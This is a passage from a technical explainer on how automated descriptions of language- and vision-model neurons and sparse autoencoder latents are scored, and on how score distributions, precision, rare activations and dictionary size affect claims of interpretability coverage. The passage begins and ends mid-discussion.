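Leo Gao found the neuron behind the "stop" example while working on the study by Bills and colleagues. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" still gets a high simulation score.

Recall is the share of a unit's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. The description "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision. For a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is roughly the square root of precision times recall. But the precision a scorer can observe depends on the test text.

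Suppose a large collection of text contains "stop" 2,000 times, including 70 times after "don't" and 30 times after "won't". The last two columns give the approximate simulation scores of three descriptions of the example latent, first on the whole collection and then on a top-and-random test that happens to include "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

| Description | Recall | Precision | Score on all text | Score on top-and-random text |
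|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 100% | 5% | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| "stop after don't" | 70% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad description beats the narrow one and ties with the correct one on the small test, but it is by far the worst on the whole collection. Gao and colleagues expected this failure to become more severe as dictionaries grow and their latents become rarer and more specific.

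The problem appears to extend well beyond one neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons as literal claims that a neuron is active on all text that refers to the described concept and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. Puri and colleagues compared a full sample of published descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons to the tenth with the highest simulation scores. The top tenth had only slightly better clarity, and its purity was worse.

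Measuring precision properly requires testing the description on a lot of text, which takes a great deal of compute when a large language model makes every prediction. Gao and colleagues instead tried descriptions made of short token patterns with wildcards, which a computer can match against any amount of text with much less compute. To build one, they took up to 16 activating passages and cut each down to the shortest ending that still activated the latent at half strength or more. They then checked which tokens they could replace without losing the activation. One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Token patterns can't express anything as abstract as a topic or a tone, so the method measures precision well only for the simplest latents.

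The alternative is to keep descriptions in English and choose harder inactive passages. EleutherAI tried taking these passages from text that activates latents with similar directions. For the "stop" latent, these might be passages about bus stops or full stops. The method didn't properly account for similar latents being active on the same text, and EleutherAI reported the results only in an appendix.

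### Rare activations and false alarms

A description with low error rates can still have very low precision if the unit is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and a description correctly classifies 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9, which would count as very good in most papers. In a million tokens, the latent is active on 100, and the description correctly flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 999,900, which adds 99,990 false positives. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 100,080, or about 0.09%.

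The correlation also drops sharply on natural text. If the latent is either on or off, the description has a correlation of 0.8 on a test where the latent is active on half the tokens, which accounts for 64% of the variance. On natural text, the same error rates give a correlation of 0.027, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance.

Detection judges passages rather than single tokens, which helps only a little, even though a passage has many chances to contain an activation. With passages of 32 tokens, at most about one in 300 contains an activation of this latent. If a scorer judged 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones correctly, no more than 3% of the passages it flagged would contain an activation.

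For half of the flagged tokens to be right, with recall still at 90%, the description would have to be correct on 99.991% of inactive tokens. Some descriptions come close. For the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, the description "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%, and the script makes up only 0.13% of all tokens. They report a correlation of 0.74 between the script and the latent over 40 million tokens. If we ignore differences in activation strength, this implies that the latent is active on roughly two thirds of Arabic tokens, so the description would be a false alarm on about 0.04% of all tokens. Bricken and colleagues could measure this because a simple program can recognise Arabic characters, but few descriptions are so easy to check.

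A short test can't establish this precision. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random inactive passages, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. For the latent that is active on one token in 10,000, a description with a perfect detection score could therefore be wrong on 90% of the passages it flags. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.01%, the scorer would have to make no errors on about 30,000 inactive passages for each latent in the sample.

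## The distribution of scores for neurons

A list of several hundred thousand scores is too long to read, so researchers plot the scores. A histogram shows how many units fall in each range of scores, and a cumulative curve shows the share of units that score below each value. Neurons are useful for learning to read both plots because researchers have scored every neuron in two language models and tens of millions of units in vision models.

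### Reading a histogram and a cumulative curve

This example uses two invented layers of 1,000 neurons each, both scored by simulation. Layer A's score distribution has a shape typical of the first large study, from 2023. Layer B's has two peaks, like those of a few layers of a newer model in a 2024 study.

| Score | Layer A: neurons | Layer A: share so far | Layer B: neurons | Layer B: share so far |
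|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 450 | 45% | 40 | 4% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 250 | 70% | 120 | 16% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 120 | 82% | 180 | 34% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 70 | 89% | 110 | 45% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 45 | 93.5% | 70 | 52% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 30 | 96.5% | 110 | 63% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 98.5% | 190 | 82% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 11 | 99.6% | 130 | 95% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

The histogram plots the counts, and the cumulative curve plots the running shares. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. In layer A, the curve reaches 45% at a score of 0.1 and 70% at 0.2, so the median is about 0.12. The quartiles are the scores at which the curve crosses 25% and 75%, and half of the neurons score between them. The quartiles are about 0.06 and 0.24 in layer A, and about 0.25 and 0.66 in layer B.

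Layer A's mean is about 0.18, higher than its median because a few high scores pull it up. Layer B's neurons form two groups, one centred on about 0.25 and the other on about 0.65. The layer's mean (0.46) and median (0.47) both fall in the dip between these peaks, where there are only 70 neurons, so neither describes a typical neuron. Reporting the centre and size of each group is more useful.

The curve also shows coverage at any bar. With a bar of 0.5, 6.5% of the neurons in layer A and 48% of those in layer B count as explained. With a bar of 0.7, only 1.5% and 18% do. Layer B's coverage falls by 30 points because the bar has moved through the upper peak of its scores. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the bar changes coverage a lot, so a single coverage figure is least informative there.

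A spike at exactly zero, which appears as a vertical jump in the curve, can have a technical cause. If the scorer predicts the same number for every token, the correlation is undefined, and a program may record it as zero. Those neurons should be counted separately. A broad peak near zero, as in layer A, more likely means that many descriptions predict almost nothing. Unlike a cumulative curve, a histogram groups scores into bands, which can also mislead. Wide bands can merge two peaks, and narrow ones can turn noise into extra peaks.

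### GPT-2 XL in 2023

Bills and colleagues published a description and a score for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which later repeated the exercise on a newer model, reports that the GPT-2 XL scores averaged 0.151 and that the histogram for most layers peaked close to zero. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more.

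The mean of 0.151 gives little idea of how few neurons score 0.8 or higher. If no score were negative, that mean would allow up to 19% of neurons to reach 0.8, almost sixty times the actual share.

The neurons in the high-scoring tail are also unusual. OpenAI described most of them as not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 didn't understand many interesting neurons elsewhere. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, so a reader who browses only the best descriptions mainly sees neurons from those layers.

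Some of the high scores also depended on the original test. Lee and colleagues took random neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, had GPT-4 describe them again with the original prompt, and had GPT-3.5 score the new descriptions. The mean score was 0.23. For neurons drawn at random from the whole model, the mean was 0.12, down from 0.151. The weaker scorer probably lowered both figures. But the selected neurons lost at least a third of their score and the random ones only about a fifth, as one would expect if some of the selected neurons had originally scored well by luck. The original descriptions had also gone through extra refining steps, which may account for part of the drop.

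A low-scoring description can still look right to a person. Five members of the same team rated GPT-4's new descriptions of neurons from the selected group while looking at each neuron's activations, and the average rating was 4.4 out of 5. A description can fit the examples a rater sees but poorly predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text.

The choice of neurons as units seems to explain some of the low scores too. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that would score higher. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the predicted activations more closely, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and scored higher than roughly 98.5% of those neurons. The explainer and scorer evidently work well on some directions.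 These results don't show that the layer has been explained, because the search selected directions for their scores and didn't test whether the model uses them.

### Llama 3.1 in 2024

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 of these neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). They gave each neuron two descriptions, one for positive values and one for negative, because these neurons can take large values in either direction. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

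Because each neuron has two scores, anyone claiming coverage must define what counts as an explained neuron. Suppose 60% of the positive descriptions and 60% of the negative ones score above a threshold. The share of neurons with at least one good description could be from 60% to 100%, and the share with two could be from 20% to 60%. A histogram that pools both sets of scores doesn't show where in these ranges the shares fall.

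The distributions looked very different from those for GPT-2 XL. Most of the layers' peaks were close to or above 0.5. Layers 14 to 18 and layers 30 and 31 had two peaks, so in those layers the neurons seem to fall into an easier and a harder group. But nearly everything about the procedure had changed:

| | Bills and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
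| Source of examples | 50,000 passages | a million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text |
| What the explainer sees | every token paired with its activation | text with the strongly activating tokens marked |
| Choice of description | GPT-4's, after some refining | best of 25 for each direction |
| Scorer | GPT-4 with a prompt | an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task |
| Typical peak | near 0 | near or above 0.5 |

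Choi and colleagues got higher scores when they marked tokens in the prompt their own way than when they used the older format, which paired tokens with activations. The new format can't fully explain why their scores were above 0.151, because they were above it even with the older format. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that simpler prompts raised the mean score for random neurons from 0.10 to as much as 0.12 when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no reliable difference with GPT-4.

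Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled descriptions can greatly raise a neuron's score. For one neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", five descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, an average of 0.25. Some of the gain can be luck, because the published distributions use the same passages that the researchers used to choose the best description. This problem is small, since the scores of 100 random neurons differed by only 0.04 on average on fresh passages and were often slightly lower.

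**Scorer.** The clearest measurement of the scorer's effect comes from Choi and colleagues, who scored the same descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons twice on fresh passages. The mean score was 0.61 with the fine-tuned scorer and 0.38 with a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Changing only the scorer therefore lowered the mean by 0.23, about half the difference between 0.61 and the score of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL.

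It isn't clear which scorer is fairer. A prompted model may understand a description but still be bad at predicting token-by-token numbers, in which case its score would understate the description's quality. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of pairs of machine-written descriptions and real activations, and Choi and colleagues warn that it could have learned patterns linking the two that a human reader wouldn't see. Using the higher figure to support a claim about what people can understand requires some evidence that people could make the same predictions.

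Nobody measured the effects of changing the model and changing the text separately. A much larger collection of text supplies stronger examples, which may also resemble each other more and so be easier to describe. Most of the test consists of such examples, since it uses the 20 strongest held-out passages and only 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often have activations below this top range, where the description may not apply.

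Some of the rise probably comes from better descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. In the 2024 study, automated descriptions scored higher than a human expert's on 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned scorer and on 65 with the prompted one, though the expert made about three attempts per neuron and the automated method made 25. The expert's descriptions and the automated ones also tended to score low on the same neurons, which suggests that some neurons are hard to describe briefly by either method.

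### Units in vision models

Vision researchers have scored far more units than language researchers, using a test that needs no verbal description. A person sees one set of images that strongly activate a unit and another set that activate it least, then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the person with a program that measures how similar the images are. For individual units, the program's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows.

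Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The average score per model ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and the 95th percentile was about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the 5th percentile varied a lot. Models with a narrow or medium spread of scores had a single peak with a tail towards low scores. Those with the widest spread had a second, lower peak just above 0.5, which the researchers interpret as a group of mostly uninterpretable units.

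A difference of 0.11 between average scores can therefore reflect a large difference in coverage. Suppose the units in the upper peak average 0.92 and those in the lower peak average 0.55. A model with a mean of 0.80 would have about a third of its units in the lower peak, while a model with a mean of 0.91 would have only about 3% there.

To check the tails, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models and ran the test with 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is good evidence that the low tail contains units people find hard, and isn't just noise in the program.

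The level of the lower peak is harder to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the human test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, which Colin and colleagues attribute to people ruling out the image that resembled the contrasting set. A score just above 0.5 may therefore not show that people understood the unit.

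These baselines also affect comparisons between models. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the baselines reverses the order, leaving ResNet-50 with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with 26. Dividing each result by the gap between the model's baseline and 100% gives about 57% for both, so it may be fairest to call them tied.

Neuron scores can also hide differences in what models represent. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found that ResNet50 was more interpretable than another network, VGG16, only when they tested learned directions instead of neurons. ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons, which makes its individual neurons harder to interpret.

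### Layer depth and model size

In GPT-2 XL, scores fell with depth. OpenAI also reported that its method worked worse on larger models and suggested that the later layers of those models might be the reason. Scores in later studies don't follow a single pattern with depth. In Llama, the mean score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises, and Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with two other explainers.

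Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, found different patterns in three models. They split each neuron's behaviour into several meanings and refined a separate description for each. Their mean simulation scores, from the earliest layer tested to the latest, were:

| Model | Layers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
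| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Scores decline with depth in Gemma and stay almost level in Qwen. Llama's low value at layer 10 fits the dip that Choi and colleagues found.

These figures are useful for comparing layers but are weak evidence about coverage. Liu and colleagues tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which is 1.4% of a Llama layer. They also gave each neuron between two and six descriptions on average and scored each description on the passages that belong to its own meaning. If a neuron has five descriptions that each score 0.5, those scores don't measure how well the five together predict its activation on ordinary text. The paper reports only means, so the number of neurons that score near zero is unknown.

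In vision models, the average score starts high, drops over the first fifth of the network, climbs steadily, and falls again in the last tenth. Results from a few layers of a model are therefore likely to depend on which layers are sampled.

The evidence on size is also mixed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports no practically relevant differences between nine models in human tests. With 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues could detect a correlation of about −0.5 between a model's accuracy at classifying images and its average score. Wider layers tended to score higher. Llama's neurons scored far above those of the smaller GPT-2 XL, but the two models were scored with different methods, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's finding about size, which used the same method for every model.

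High scores don't require a capable model. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of a ResNet-50 scored above 0.5 on average before training, apparently because many responded to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then gradually replaces them with more complex ones.

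### Neurons in models built to be sparse

Another way to raise scores is to train a model whose neurons are easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, each of five layers has 8,192 neurons, and a gate keeps only the eight strongest on each token, so the average neuron is active on about one token in 1,000. This model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the ordinary model. An ordinary model with as many neurons per layer scored 0.667, so the extra neurons explain only a small part of the difference.

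The paper doesn't show the distribution of scores, but its confidence interval gives a clue. For the sparse model, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.82 to 0.91 over 100 neurons. If the interval reflects variation between neurons, the standard deviation of their scores is:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (2 × 1.96) × √100 ≈ 0.23

That is a very wide spread for a mean of 0.866. If every score lay between 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation couldn't exceed 0.22, and it would reach 0.22 only if about 27 neurons scored 0.5 and the other 73 scored 1. The interval is rounded, which leaves some room for error, and a few scores below 0.5 would widen the spread. Still, a large group of neurons with nearly perfect scores and a smaller group near chance would fit the figures much better than 100 neurons that all score about 0.87.

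The researchers also checked 20 random neurons by hand, with more favourable results. They read text from several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each neuron, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. If a quarter of all neurons had no clear meaning, 20 successes in a row would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Perhaps many low-scoring neurons do have a clear meaning, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards, failed to describe it or to apply the description. Judging a neuron from its examples is also easier than predicting where it will activate.

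Even taken at face value, the result applies only to a small model trained on short children's stories. Its neurons mostly follow surface grammar, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and the stories require few of the abstract or specialised concepts that a large model uses. About 3.5% of its neurons are dead. The figure was 22.9% in the sparsest of the widest models from the same experiment, which had twice as many neurons per layer, so a more extreme version of the design can have more neurons that no description can cover.

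## The distribution of scores for sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers can train an SAE on an existing model instead of building a new one with sparse neurons. The SAE's latents usually score well above the model's neurons. The shape of the distribution is harder to establish, because most studies score only a few dozen to a few thousand latents per SAE, and many publish only a mean or a plot without numbers.

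### The 2023 ratings

For the first large comparison, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. One team member, working blind, interpreted each unit as a whole and then rated sampled intervals separately on the 14-point scale. This produced ratings for 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, or two to three per unit.

The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented. The median latent interval scored 12. "Very subjectively", the researchers considered a rating above 8 quite interpretable. At least half of the latent intervals scored well above that, but the median doesn't show how many scored 8 or below.

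The share of latents that pass at every strength is also lower than the share of intervals that pass, unless the failures are all in the same latents. Suppose 80% of intervals rate above 8 and each latent has three intervals. If the intervals passed or failed independently, 51% of latents would pass on all three. Intervals of one latent share an interpretation, so the real share would probably be between 51% and 80%.

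The team also ran two automated tests. In the first, Claude described each unit and then predicted its activation on 540 tokens, some of them drawn from across the unit's activation range. Latents again scored much higher than neurons, but both distributions had a spike at exactly zero. The spike came from units for which Claude predicted the same value, usually zero, on every token. These units are unexplained, but a better scorer might still predict some of their activations from the same descriptions.

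The second test measured how well the description predicts the unit's effect on the output. A language model used the description to distinguish tokens that the unit makes more likely from randomly chosen ones. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, these scores are 0.48 and 0.16. Both are averages over units.

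### Medians, quartiles and lower tails

Paulo and colleagues published quartiles as well as medians, for a test set of just over 500 latents:

| Units | Fuzzing: median (quartiles) | Detection: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
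| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |

The neuron rows count only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which makes neurons look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

On detection, the larger Gemma SAE's lower quartile (0.63) is almost the same as the neurons' upper quartile (0.64), so about three quarters of the latents score higher than about three quarters of the neurons. But a quarter of the latents score 0.63 or less, which is at most about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Noise can't explain much of the spread among the latents, because a score based on 200 passages has a standard error of only about 0.03.

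Llama's detection scores are more spread out below the median than above it. A quarter of the latents score between 0.83 and 0.85, while the next quarter down score between 0.68 and 0.83. There may be a long tail below 0.68, but the table stops at the lower quartile.

The same paper gives a median simulation score of 0.29 for 100 latents, with quartiles of 0.28 and 0.32. This range is surprisingly narrow, given that the paper's examples include latents with scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. It may be an error range for the median, mislabeled as quartiles. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also found widely varying scores. The first five latents in one dictionary, an arbitrary selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. For their main comparison of 150 latents per method, they published only means and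 confidence intervals.

Transcoders seem to have fewer poorly explained latents than SAEs. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on the same layers and scored about 500 latents from each. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the SAE averaged 0.746 on fuzzing and 0.702 on detection, while the transcoder averaged 0.854 and 0.787. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where the SAE averaged 0.805 on fuzzing and a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, averaged 0.846.

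The plot shows a wider spread of scores for SAEs than for transcoders, but the paper gives no quartiles. Because no score can exceed 1, the mean limits how many latents can have low scores. At most 37% of the Pythia transcoder's latents can score 0.6 or less on fuzzing, compared with at most 64% of the SAE's. The true shares are probably much smaller.

Larger samples don't always come with more detailed results. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes 2,000 latents in each of several SAEs and has a small Llama model match each description to one of five passages. Average accuracy was between 37% and 47%, against 20% for guessing, but the paper doesn't show scores for individual latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* computes a score for each latent but reports only group averages. Paulo and colleagues released descriptions for entire SAEs, including those with 131,000 latents,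 but their published score distributions come from samples of a few hundred. None of these papers publishes a score for every latent in an SAE, as was done for every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

The intruder test, which doesn't depend on descriptions, gives some idea of the low end of the distribution. Of the 56 latents that Paulo and Belrose tested themselves, a third scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, close to the chance level of 20%. With so few latents, the true share below 30% could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. Individual scores are also rough, since most are based on 10 to 20 attempts. A latent with a true accuracy of 50% would score below 30% about one time in twenty.

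### From the strongest activations to the weakest

A single latent can be easy to explain when it is strongly active and hard to explain when it is weakly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from a transcoder trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its activations, the latent responds to text inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it also responds to many kinds of text unrelated to code. A description mentioning only docstrings would fit at least 70% of the latent's activations, and a larger share of its summed activation.

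Bricken and colleagues found the same tendency in their ratings: stronger activation intervals fit the interpretation better than weaker ones. They suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the feature it should have learned. For example, suppose a latent should respond to property A but tilts 18 degrees towards an unrelated property B. If each property has a strength of 10 when present, the latent's activation is about 9.5 for A and 3.1 for B, ignoring the encoder's threshold.

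All the strongest examples would show A, so an explainer given only those would describe A. But if B occurs on nine times as many tokens as A, B would account for 90% of the latent's activations and about 75% of its summed activation. A higher threshold could remove the response to B, but it would also exclude weaker cases of A.

How bad the results for weak activations look depends on how researchers divide the activation range. Equal intervals, like those in the 2023 ratings, give the strongest activations weight far out of proportion to their number. Suppose a latent's activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and few strong ones, and the maximum is eight times the mean. The lowest of 11 equal intervals then contains 52% of the activations, and the top five contain about 1.3% in total. Deciles each contain a tenth of the activations, and the lowest five would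 all fit inside the first interval.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises displays of examples from equal intervals for this reason. It proposes labelling each interval with its share of the latent's activations, so that readers can see whether a clear pattern applies to half of the activations or to one in a hundred.

In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, where it was still well above chance. The latents with the best overall scores stayed above 75% in every decile, so much of the decline must come from the other latents.

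A second experiment tested whether a latent's meaning changes with its strength. All five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If the latent stood for a single property that is either present or absent, a model could only guess which passage was the odd one out, and would be right 20% of the time. When four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model found the odd one 51% of the time.

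In the reverse arrangement, with one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy was only about 13%, below chance. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of whatever the weak ones had in common, so the model picked a weak one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both on-off and limited to one meaning. The difference between the two arrangements also doesn't fit the idea that a latent simply measures how much of one thing is present.

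The examples used to write a description affect how quickly its accuracy falls as activations weaken. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations. Using examples from the whole range of activation strengths reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. This raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. Accuracy also fell more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs, which suggests that the latents themselves are partly responsible for the drop.

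Quirke and colleagues tried to eliminate weak activations by training transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. They scored the latents with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The average score improved, but the new transcoders also had more latents that were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. One latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder used for comparison was active on more than 10%.

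### Frequency, dictionary size and layer

Because of those very frequent latents, an average that counts every latent equally can differ from one that weights latents by how often they activate. In the SmolLM2-135M experiments, the on-off transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on the plain average but often scored lower on the weighted one. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the on-off transcoders scored higher on both averages. Weighting lowered even the ordinary transcoder's fuzzing score in that run from 0.78 to 0.66, so its most frequent latents must have scored worse than average.

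*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts protein structure. In an early comparison, almost none of the latents in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable. The main test used latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. Of the 141 latents scored, 61 (43%) did significantly better than chance on the intruder test, compared with about seven expected by luck. Because the test covered only that band, the 43% is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

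Very rare latents can be just as bad. In several of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a histogram of activation frequencies had two peaks, for instance at about one token in 10 million and one in 100,000. They inspected the latents informally and found almost all of the more frequent group interpretable, but almost none of the rarer group. They suspect that the rarer group is a by-product of training the SAE and doesn't reflect anything in the language model.

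Frequency and strength both affect how much of the total activation a latent accounts for. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, called a latent's average share its dominance and compared latents of different dominance in more than 600 SAEs. In their test, a language model reads a description of a latent and ranks three passages by how strongly they should activate it. A random ranking would be right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%.

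This gap is small, and 35% of the SAEs didn't show it. It was larger in designs that allow a fixed number of active latents per token, where the most dominant quarter of latents scored about 59% and the others about 64%. It also remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents of similar frequency. A few dominant latents can still have a large effect on coverage by activity. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on an average input. If all ten were unexplained, coverage by activity would fall by about eight points, but coverage by number of latents would fall by at most a quarter of a point, because the dictionaries had at least 4,000 latents.

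**Dictionary size.** Larger dictionaries tend to score higher. In Gemma 2 9B, going from 16,000 to 131,000 latents raised detection scores throughout the middle of the distribution by four to six points. Part of this increase may come from the test, because text that activates a very specific latent is easier to tell apart from random text. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) also reports higher scores for larger dictionaries, using pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. But it takes the largest response among all the latents for each pair and combines the results into one score for the SAE, so a dictionary could do well with a few excellent latents and thousands of meaningless ones.

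Larger dictionaries do worse on a different test. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activate a latent, then measured the share that also activated it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million latents.

The most detailed analysis covered a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 had enough usable examples to test. Of those, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's interpretability test, which is 65% of the latents tested but only 13% of those drawn. Of these high-scoring latents, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

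These failures don't seem to come from badly written passages. When people compared passages that had failed to activate a high-scoring latent with its real examples, they rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating passages. A latent whose examples all concern watermelons may therefore ignore many other mentions of watermelons, and the description "watermelons" would be too broad.

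**Layer.** Studies differ on how scores change with depth. In Gemma 2 9B, scores were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed level. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found that the advantage of latents over other directions shrank with depth. By layer 4, latents scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that later latents may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

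The second explanation fits the results of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). Liu and Deng read each latent's meaning from the weights of the SAE and the model, without using any text. One version of their test checks whether the ten next tokens that the latent most strongly promotes are similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A second version looks at the input tokens that would activate the latent.

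In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the earliest layers passed the output version, but more than half did in the last layer. The pass rate on the input version was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Anyone using only one version would conclude that half the model was nearly uninterpretable. In two Gemma 2 models, pass rates on both versions fell toward the middle layers and then rose again.

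On average, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed the output version. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so no more than half of that layer's latents could pass. The comparison between layers is more reliable, and it changed little when they moved the cutoffs. A latent can fail the test and still have an explanation, since a latent for a broad topic might promote a wide variety of words.

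### Several meanings behind a good score

A latent can have two unrelated meanings and still score well on detection with a description of only one. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. Suppose its description mentions only Socrates, and a perfect scorer applies it to activating passages and random inactive ones. The scorer accepts the passages about Socrates, misses those about Los Angeles and correctly rejects the rest. If m is the share of activating passages that the description covers, then:

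balanced accuracy = (1 + m) / 2

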